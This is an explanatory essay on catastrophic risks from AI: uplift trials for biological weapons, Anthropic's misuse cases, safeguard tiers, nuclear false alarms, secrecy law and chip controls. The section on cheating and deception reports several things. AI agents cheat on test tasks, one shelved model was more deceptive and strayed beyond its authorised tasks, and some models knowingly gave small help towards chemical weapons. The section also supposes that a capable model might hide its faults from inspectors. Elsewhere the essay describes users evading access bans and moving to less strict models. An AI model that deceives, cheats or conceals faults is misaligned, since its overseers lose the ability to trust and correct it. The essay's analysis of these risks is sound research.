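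Better models can remove one of the two barriers much more easily than the other. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope much better with the vague or badly worded questions beginners tend to ask. These improvements are a good reason to expect more uplift from a new trial and to doubt the forecast of 7%. But the reanalysis did not measure uplift, because nobody in it used the improved advice in a laboratory.

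### Much larger gains on a screen

Trials that involve no laboratory work have found far more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were of about the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so better AI can't explain the difference between the two results.

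The multiple sounds more impressive than the underlying scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical review of the study, reports accuracy of about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so people with AI still got most answers wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also report that beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or consult colleagues. Also, only ten people without a scientific background took the written and multiple-choice tests, while 47 others each typically completed one longer problem. But the interval starts at 2.63, which leaves little doubt that AI helped beginners with tasks on paper.

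AI models working alone often scored higher than beginners using the same kind of model. The beginners sometimes made the answers worse by asking the wrong questions or rejecting good advice. This suggests that people could get more from existing models by learning to use them better. In the Active Site trial, however, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

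The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar gain in written work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure in virology, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this is not the same as being 4.7 times as likely to succeed. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible procedure, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI.

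UK AISI also reports that beginners in its own unpublished studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second result conflicts with the Active Site finding on heavy users. Without the studies' details, outsiders cannot tell whether AI caused the success or whether the most motivated participants both used it more and worked harder.

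### Why a high test score may not help a beginner

AI models have overtaken specialists on many written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research, the leading model in early 2025 scored higher than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities. Anthropic found that its Claude models rose from below expert level to well above it within a year. On UK AISI's questions about failed experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than people with doctorates.

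Such a model might still do little for a beginner at the bench. Specialists write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the facts that matter. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which facts matter, and often cannot tell when the answer is wrong. The tests also treat each question separately, while a single mistake can make a laboratory project fail. If a model gave correct advice 95% of the time, a person who needed 20 pieces of advice would get 20 correct ones only about 36% of the time. At 99%, the figure would be about 82%. A small improvement in reliability could therefore make a project much more likely to succeed, although people can also notice a failure and try again.

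Newer models still have trouble with some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects in drug discovery and genomics, and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so an experienced scientist might get much more from them than a beginner. However, the criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, and a different choice might sometimes have been just as good.

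### People who already have training

Someone with a biology degree may be a more worrying user than a beginner, because they could spot more of an AI's errors and would need less help with the practical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring subjects may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the subject itself mainly gain speed and breadth.

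The most detailed recent evidence comes from two trials of Claude Mythos Preview, whose results Anthropic, the model's developer, published in April 2026. In one, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult task in virology. Graders scored the procedures against a detailed list. The 12 people who used the model, with its safeguards removed, averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the six who had only the internet. The groups were very small, but the difference was statistically significant.

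The graders also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of them on average, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Even the best procedure had two, so none would have worked. The higher average score still reflects a real improvement, because people had fewer errors left to find. Anthropic adds that even a perfect procedure would be hard for an expert to carry out.

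In the other trial, ten biologists used the model to develop a plan for a biological catastrophe. The graders judged none of the plans to be both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. Outside specialists who examined the model separately mostly rated it useful for saving time, and several thought it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people are worst at spotting errors in subjects they don't know.

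All of this work was done on paper. No public trial appears to have tested whether AI helps experienced biologists in the laboratory. This is the largest gap in the evidence, since capable people have done most of the damage in the past and would be the first to reach a dangerous level with a little extra help. Such a trial would be harder to run because experts' time is expensive, there are fewer of them, and their skill varies so much that the organisers would need a large group to detect a moderate effect.

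### Results that go out of date

The models in the Active Site trial were being replaced while it was under way. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and participants gained access to it then. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, most people had stopped using the models tested. A review published in September 2026 still relied on that trial and the screen-based study by Zhang and colleagues, and there seems to have been no public repeat with newer models.

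Money is not the main reason. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading sets of biology test questions did, but took four people more than a year of full-time work. METR thinks later trials could be quicker, and suggests that AI companies could fund them jointly or that government institutes could run them.

AI companies have published few trials of their own. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) covered seven leading AI developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. That trial compared groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to write a plan. Groups that small can reveal a very large effect but not a moderate one.

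The companies' own judgements have become less reassuring. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos 5 still fell short of the level at which it could help a well-resourced team create new kinds of biological or chemical weapon. But it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could give such a team significant help. In September MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the public evidence on the next version, Mythos 5.1. It found that Anthropic's similar conclusion rested mostly on tests in which people worked with the model, and on the model's lack of strategic judgement in those tests. Automated tests are much faster, but the strongest models score so well on many of them that those tests no longer help settle the question.

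### Why there are no such trials for nuclear or chemical weapons

Nobody has published a comparable trial for nuclear or chemical weapons. Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lists uplift trials only under biology and covers chemical, radiological and nuclear risks under separate headings. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed chemical risk by having two specialists in chemical weapons question the model, with no control group. The company says it concentrates on the risks with the largest consequences, which favours biology over chemistry.

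Randomised trials also work well outside biology. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned one with 157 participants to test whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Cybersecurity suits such trials because participants can attack practice computers without hurting anyone. Biologists can similarly use a harmless virus, since producing one takes many of the same skills as producing a dangerous one.

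A nuclear trial would have no such substitute, and no organiser could give volunteers the plant and the years they would need to produce fissile material. A trial of design work alone would be possible, and the Nth Country Experiment was close to one, though it had no control group. But design is not the main obstacle, and the results of a modern version would probably be secret too. Governments may have run such studies without disclosing them.

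A chemical trial would be more practical, because volunteers could make a harmless substance that requires similar skills. But the more closely the substance resembled a real weapon, the more the trial would teach volunteers dangerous skills, and the more legal trouble it could cause. The trial may also be less informative, because Aum made sarin without AI but failed to deliver it effectively, and no responsible organiser would ask volunteers to practise delivery.

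## What the record of systems in use shows

Uplift trials measure what volunteers can do with AI on assigned tasks, but they don't show who else wants that kind of help. AI companies can see some of the people who do, because most people use the strongest models on the companies' own computers. The fullest account so far is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

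### Five cases of worrying biology

Five of the cases concern biological research. The users were working scientists, and they or their resellers had evaded Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries, and said it was not asserting that anyone intended harm.

| Research | What the safeguards did | Reason for concern | Peaceful use |
|---|---|---|---|
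| Making a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked the requests | The work was to take place at a military institute | Vaccines and treatments |
| Adapting an animal virus to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using the weakest ones | The laboratory probably had samples of the virus | Spotting dangerous natural strains early |
| How a family of viruses disables immune defences | Allowed it, and a model drafted a full grant application in about an hour | The same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus | Weakening a virus |
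| Cataloguing natural toxins and optimising them with software | Mostly allowed it | Some of the toxins cause paralysis, and a state programme supported the work | Painkillers |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Mostly allowed it | The researcher asked for deliberately vague descriptions in progress reports | Medicines |

The filters worked as designed in the last three cases. Anthropic had built them to keep beginners away from known weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, and these cases involved original work by specialists. In the second case, Anthropic judged that the model gave only a little help, mostly clerical work on data and some planning. In the third, a much stronger model supplied the central hypothesis and designed the experiments.

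Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the first case, it also warned other AI companies and government authorities. The operator of that reselling service returned within days and sent biology questions to other companies' less strict models. The virus research also continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the results. One company's refusal therefore does little to stop a determined customer if a comparable model elsewhere will answer.

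### Why intent is hard to infer

Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, goes further than Anthropic did. The article itself quotes Jacob Klein, who leads the company's work on threat intelligence, as calling the situation "incredibly nuanced" in comments to The New York Times. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) also goes further than Anthropic did, presenting the five cases as people trying to use AI to do harm.

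Researchers developing a vaccine and researchers developing a weapon may ask an AI model the same questions for months. Anyone who announces a wish to kill people is probably an amateur, because a competent conspirator would describe the work as medicine. Some scientists may not even know that they are working on a weapon. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers who believed that their work was basic or defensive science. An honest answer from one of them would have misled an investigator, and so would a transcript of their questions to an AI model, had one existed.

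The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work. Anthropic draws a milder conclusion from the cases, that states of concern are doing significant dual-use research and want American AI for it. It does not take them as evidence that an attack is imminent.

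The evidence better supports the milder conclusion. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such work is. In a separate search, it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic cannot see what people do with rival models or with weights they have downloaded. It also has an interest in the policy it bases on the cases, which is to offer the most powerful biological abilities only to customers it has checked. The cases do show that capable organisations want AI's help, which trials with beginners could not show. But people still have to do the laboratory work, as Portside points out.

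The clearest misuse in Anthropic's account involved conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic has cited this kind of help, which a website cannot give, as a reason AI might be more useful to an attacker than the internet. The group already had hardware and expertise, so the case fits the history of nuclear programmes, where outside help mattered most to organisations able to use it.

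### MI5's warning

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country on 13 October 2026. His greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might use it to develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes his warning that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons. He also described AI as a risk in itself, apart from how people might use it.

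McCallum said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). But MI5 has caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. This year it set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the UK AI Security Institute and other agencies.

The warning carries some weight because McCallum reads intelligence that outsiders cannot, but this also means they cannot check it. It is a judgement about the future from someone whose job is to look for threats. Many of his peers share it. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already made the development of a biological weapon meaningfully more likely or would do so within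 two to three years. Respondents worried most about less skilled attackers.

MI5's investigators now deal mostly with individuals and small groups instead of large networks, according to *MI5 director general gives annual threat update*, Counter Terror Business' report on McCallum's 2025 speech. They have the will to attack but lack the staff and equipment of Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological programme still failed. AI would have to make up for a great deal to make them capable of a biological attack.

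### How companies decide on stronger safeguards

Anthropic sets a capability threshold in advance and tightens its safeguards when a model reaches it, or when the company can no longer rule out that it has. In May 2025 it activated stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for Claude Opus 4. The online reference page *Bioweapons* attributes this to concern about biological and chemical weapons. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but acted as a precaution. The protections included filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights.

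A month later OpenAI said it expected its next models to reach a similar level, at which they could give beginners help they would not otherwise have had. Both companies were judging this uplift before anyone had run a large laboratory trial.

A second threshold is whether a model can help people who are already experts with dangerous research. Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models fell well below this threshold. It is no longer confident about its newest models, so it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that restrict a much wider range of biology. Such filters also obstruct legitimate scientists, so Anthropic offered the same model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which the company published in November 2026, describes Fable as the version for everyone, with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that do biomedical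 or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos.

This partly solves the problem of intent, because the company looks at who is asking as well as what they ask. None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos. But checking institutions works poorly against insiders. If the FBI is right about the anthrax letters, the attacker was a respected scientist at an army biodefence laboratory and would probably have passed such a check.

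Much of the information about nuclear weapons is secret, so an AI company cannot easily judge which questions about them are dangerous. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. The agency supplied indicators of a worrying conversation, and Anthropic used them to build a classifier, a program that separates such conversations from harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was about 96% accurate in early tests.

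Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous conversations are very rare. Suppose that one conversation in a million is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Ten million conversations would include ten dangerous ones, and the classifier would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in a thousand would be real, so people or further software would have to check the flags. The classifier costs little to run, but it restricts access to information, and the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb has been getting fissile material.

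### Two false alarms and an escape

Weapons can also do harm that nobody intends. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

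On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. Several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but nobody had passed the message on to the radar crews.

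In both cases, the error went no further because people had a second source of information and a few minutes to use it. Specialists disagree about how close either case came to war. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, his superiors might also have doubted the satellite warning, and Yeltsin may never have seriously considered firing.

In the spring of 2004, nine people fell ill after the virus that causes SARS, a severe lung disease, escaped from a national virology institute in Beijing. Investigators blamed poor safety practice, including work with virus that staff wrongly believed they had already killed. One of the infected researchers, a graduate student, travelled home by train while ill. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others.

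The SARS outbreak spread because doctors took weeks to recognise the disease. It ended because health officials isolated the patients and quarantined hundreds of their contacts, which works well against SARS because patients are most infectious once they are visibly ill. A pathogen that spread before symptoms appeared would have been much harder to stop. In the Sverdlovsk release of 1979, only people who had breathed in the anthrax spores died, because anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person.

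### Cheating and deception by AI systems

No AI accident has yet approached the scale of a weapons disaster, so the evidence is mostly misbehaviour that developers and outside testers have observed. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

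OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In early December the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
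| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model in the table cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and two models from the same company differed by a factor of nearly eight. The rate therefore depends on the model, and developers can apparently do a lot to lower it. But even a model that cheated in only 0.8% of real tasks would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower or higher, since 25 test scenarios cannot represent everything people ask an agent to do.

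Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in tests where they operated a computer through its screen. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* (2026) reports that the models sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Because the company had trained them to refuse, this is a failure of the models' own judgement as well as a route to misuse.

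Misbehaviour of this kind does not imply a hidden plan. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considered whether the company's models might sabotage its work. It argued that the models had no dangerous, coherent goals of their own, only limited misalignment in particular contexts. The evidence was experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates and tests before release. Anthropic has released much stronger models since then.

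### What each record can prove

The long nuclear peace sets only a loose upper limit on the risk, as the rule of three showed. It is also weak evidence for whether the risk is low or moderate. If the risk of war had been 0.1% a year since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, the chance of 77 years without a war would have been 0.999^77, or about 93%. At 1% a year, it would have been 0.99^77, or about 46%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now consider the lower one only about twice as likely as the higher.

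False alarms add information about one part of the risk:

yearly risk of accidental war = serious false alarms per year × chance that one leads to war

If a serious false alarm occurs once a decade and has a 1% chance of starting a war, the risk is 0.1% a year. If the chance is 10%, the risk is 1% a year. Historians can estimate the number of alarms, at least where governments have disclosed them. They cannot estimate the chance that an alarm starts a war from a handful of cases that all ended without one, because they cannot test, for example, how other officers would have responded to the 1983 alarm.

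A clean record is even weaker evidence that the risk of extinction is low. People can only look back on a past in which humanity survived, so they would see a clean record however large the risk had been.

The record of laboratory escapes is better in one respect, because some escapes caused outbreaks that investigators could follow. Most ended quickly, but small outbreaks are a poor guide to how bad the worst could be. The influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 spread around the world. It closely resembled a strain from the early 1950s, and many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The record is also incomplete because governments hide accidents. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible.

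Evidence about AI has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Failures are common, and testers can repeat the same scenario thousands of times, change one thing and see whether the failure goes away. But they cannot measure the chance that a failure grows into a catastrophe. For current models that chance may be close to zero, because a system that cheats on a task may have no aim beyond a good score and no means of resisting correction. A year of good behaviour by one system is also limited evidence about a more capable successor. In addition, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

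These failures therefore support the premise in the loss-of-control argument that training can have unintended results, but not the later premises about AI systems seeking power and defeating human attempts to stop them.

### Will warnings come in time?

Some experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller AI disasters to prompt governments to act, and some precedents support them. The SARS escape led senior Chinese health officials to resign, and China issued national rules on laboratory safety before the end of 2004. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results alone. If dangers grow gradually and misbehaviour stays visible, developers and governments will have many chances to correct their mistakes.

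This history also supports a less hopeful view. Researchers in Singapore and Taiwan had caught SARS in their laboratories in the months before the Beijing outbreak, but those warnings did not prevent it. The Soviet Union kept the 1983 false alarm secret, so it could not prompt public reform at the time. In 1998, three years after the Norwegian rocket, the American and Russian presidents agreed to create a joint centre for sharing data on missile launches, but it never opened. Governments took six years after the Gulf War to agree on stronger nuclear inspections, whereas AI companies now replace their leading models within months.

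Warnings could also fail in a way that has no parallel among weapons, because a capable AI system, unlike a satellite, might hide its faults from the engineers who inspect it. If it learned that it gets corrected when people notice deception, it might deceive only where they are unlikely to notice. A fall in detected cheating could then mean either better behaviour or better concealment, and a test that the system could recognise would not show which.

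Warnings are most likely to help with ordinary accidents and with misuse that starts small, such as cybercrime, where victims notice the harm and attackers improve gradually. They are less likely to help with an engineered pandemic, because the first successful attack could itself be catastrophic.

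## Can the mathematics of AI be withheld? What limits who can build it

Anyone who acted on a warning about AI would need to keep dangerous systems from other people. The most drastic way would be to make the underlying mathematics secret. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups, says White House officials told him in 2024 that the government could do this.

### The remark about physics

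Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met senior members of President Joe Biden's staff in May 2024. Andreessen described the meeting that December on *Honestly*, a podcast from the news site The Free Press. By his account, the officials planned to let two or three large companies develop AI under close government control and to allow no start-ups. He said he objected that they could not restrict AI because its mathematics was already public and taught everywhere. The officials, he said, replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the cold war and could do the same with the mathematics behind AI.

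He repeated the story to The New York Times in January 2025. In that version, quoted by Mind Matters, he called open-source AI "just math and code on the internet" and said the officials had talked about classifying "math or A.I." The difference matters because a government could classify particular AI systems without classifying any mathematics.

No recording or official note of the meeting is public. The closest thing to a reply came from Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and discussed start-ups and competition with him. He neither confirmed nor denied Andreessen's account, but pointed to the administration's record of supporting competition. He did not address the remark about physics because the clip Klein played him left it out.

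Sam Altman of OpenAI disputed Andreessen's description, according to TechCrunch, although his company would probably have been one of the two or three companies. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, endorsed the description in March 2026, as the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports, but nothing suggests that he was present for the discussions.

Andreessen also had a stake in the matter. He gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump in 2024, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. An official may well have said something like what he remembers, but there is little sign that it was policy. Around July 2024, two months after the meeting, the Biden administration published a report on models whose weights anyone can download, which concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them.

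### Born secret

The US government made some nuclear knowledge secret through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created "restricted data", which covers information about making or using nuclear weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the law applies from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. This is why the design in the Nth Country Experiment became secret as soon as the physicists wrote it down.

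But Congress never classified nuclear physics as a whole. Universities went on teaching it, and officials released much once-secret research during the 1950s. Secrecy can also draw attention to a subject. Early in the Second World War, American physicists agreed to stop publishing work on fission. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed the silence in 1942, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

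The courts have barely tested the born-secret rule. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government sued to stop The Progressive, a small political magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had used public sources and interviews and had no access to classified documents. The government argued that a person could create restricted data by combining public facts. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly restricting speech for a time.

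While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. Because the appeal court never ruled, it is still unclear whether the government can constitutionally apply the born-secret rule to private work. The case shows that a judge may block a publication in advance if the feared harm is extreme enough, but that this achieves little when other people can work out the same information.

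No comparable law covers AI. Under the ordinary classification rules President Obama set out in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and they cannot classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. Companies and universities produced most of the mathematics of AI. To withhold it, Congress would have to pass a born-secret law for AI, which would come decades too late for the basic methods. The calculus is centuries old, the standard way of computing the slope of the error became widely known in 1986, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017.

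### The failure to restrict cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics of secret communication, is a closer precedent than nuclear physics. Governments dominated the subject until the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing powerful methods. In 1978 the American government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order within months after protests. Intelligence officials then persuaded some researchers to submit papers for review before publication, but submission was voluntary.

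Export law was the government's stronger tool, because it classed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, the human-readable form of a program. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeal panel agreed, by two votes to one, and held that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained publication because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no guarantee of a prompt court hearing.

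The appeal court then withdrew this opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* left no binding precedent. Later that year another appeal court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, though the government may still regulate what the code does if it has a strong enough reason.

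A law against publishing the mathematics of AI, or ordinary source code, would face the same objections. It is less clear whether they would apply to a law against publishing model weights. The *Bernstein* panel relied on programmers' use of source code to exchange ideas. Nobody reads the 100 billion numbers in a model's weights for ideas, so a court might decide that weights are more like a machine than a paper.

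Companies don't need a law to keep their newest techniques secret, and the leading ones now publish much less than they used to. This gives them a lead, but probably a short one. Buchanan worried that people talk about the techniques at some San Francisco house parties, even if they don't share the models.

Encryption ran on ordinary personal computers, so once the method was public, the government had nothing scarce left to control. Nuclear secrecy lasted longer, and its failure mattered less because a reader of Morland's article still had no fissile material. Like building a nuclear weapon, training a leading AI model requires a scarce resource.

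### What the training formula costs

Researchers estimate the compute needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are essentially its weights, and a token is a word or piece of a word. For each token, the model uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six.

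Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^18. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. With fewer chips, the wait soon becomes impractical:

| Chips | Time to train the model |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 days |
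| 1,000 | 174 days |
| 100 | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 475 years |

The assumed speed is realistic. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that it trained V3, a model released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and that the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second.

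Anyone can look up the formula, but the chips are expensive. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 10,000 of them would cost $300 million, not counting the building and a power supply of more than ten megawatts. Renting them for 17 days at $2 an hour each would cost only about $8 million. These figures leave out failed runs, experiments, salaries and the later stages of training, which together can cost much more than the final run. The strongest models also take far more compute than this one. Still, renting is so much cheaper than buying that a government that wants to restrict AI has to consider who uses the chips as well as who owns them.

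Electricity and skilled engineers are scarce, as chips are. Buchanan says that the AI companies' most specific request to the White House was for help with electricity, because they found it hard to get enough in the United States. But a country can build power stations without anyone's permission, and engineers can change employers, whereas very few companies can make the chips.

### Chips compared with fissile material

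In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue for regulating AI through chips. They say compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large amounts of it are detectable, suppliers can deny it to particular users, officials can count it, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Much the same is true of fissile material, though the similarity is closer on some points than others.

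| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | A state can make its own if it can run an enrichment plant or reactor | Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits |
| Detection | Production plants are conspicuous and the material is radioactive | Large data centres use a lot of power and give off heat, but a single chip has no such signature |
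| Counting | Inspectors measure it, and a few missing kilograms matter | Officials can count chips, and only thousands of missing ones matter much |
| Ordinary uses | Few sites hold weapons-grade material | Businesses all over the world use the chips |
| Use from a distance | Impossible | Customers can rent chips in another country |
| Ageing | Lasts for thousands of years | Falls behind newer chips within a few years |
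| Copying the product | Every weapon needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy them almost for free |

The supply of chips is in one respect more concentrated than the supply of fissile material ever was. North Korea produces its own plutonium, but no country can currently make the most advanced chips without foreign machines or parts. The supply is also easier to restrict because building advanced AI takes thousands of chips, so smuggling ten achieves very little.

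The last row of the table shows the greatest weakness of chip controls. They let a government limit who trains a model but give it much less influence over who uses copies of it, a problem with no nuclear parallel.

### Doing more with fewer chips

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated that this requirement had halved about every eight months for language models. If that rate continued, the model that took 10,000 chips 17 days could be trained in the same time with 1,250 chips after two years and about 156 after four.

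The strongest developers benefit from better algorithms too, and they use the savings to build stronger models. Buchanan therefore distinguishes the race at the frontier, where companies will go on needing enormous amounts of compute, from the race behind it, where last year's abilities become cheaper and spread. Chip controls suit a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, because the frontier keeps moving. They are much less useful for keeping a particular ability away from everyone else, because the cost of that ability keeps falling.

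When DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025, some commentators concluded that large companies and huge data centres were unnecessary. Buchanan disagreed, noting that DeepSeek's chief executive had named advanced chips as the company's biggest obstacle, ahead of money and talent. The executive had some motive to say so, since a shortage of chips makes the company's results look more impressive, but it would be an odd thing to say if chips did not matter.

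A developer can also save compute by distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training a new model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights. The new model still takes compute to train, and it learns only what the answers reveal, so distillation is better for catching up with the stronger model than for surpassing it. The stronger model's owner can look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but cannot take back the answers they have already received.

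### Renting and smuggling

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but for years they did not clearly stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

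Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to sell advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in, or with a parent company in, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

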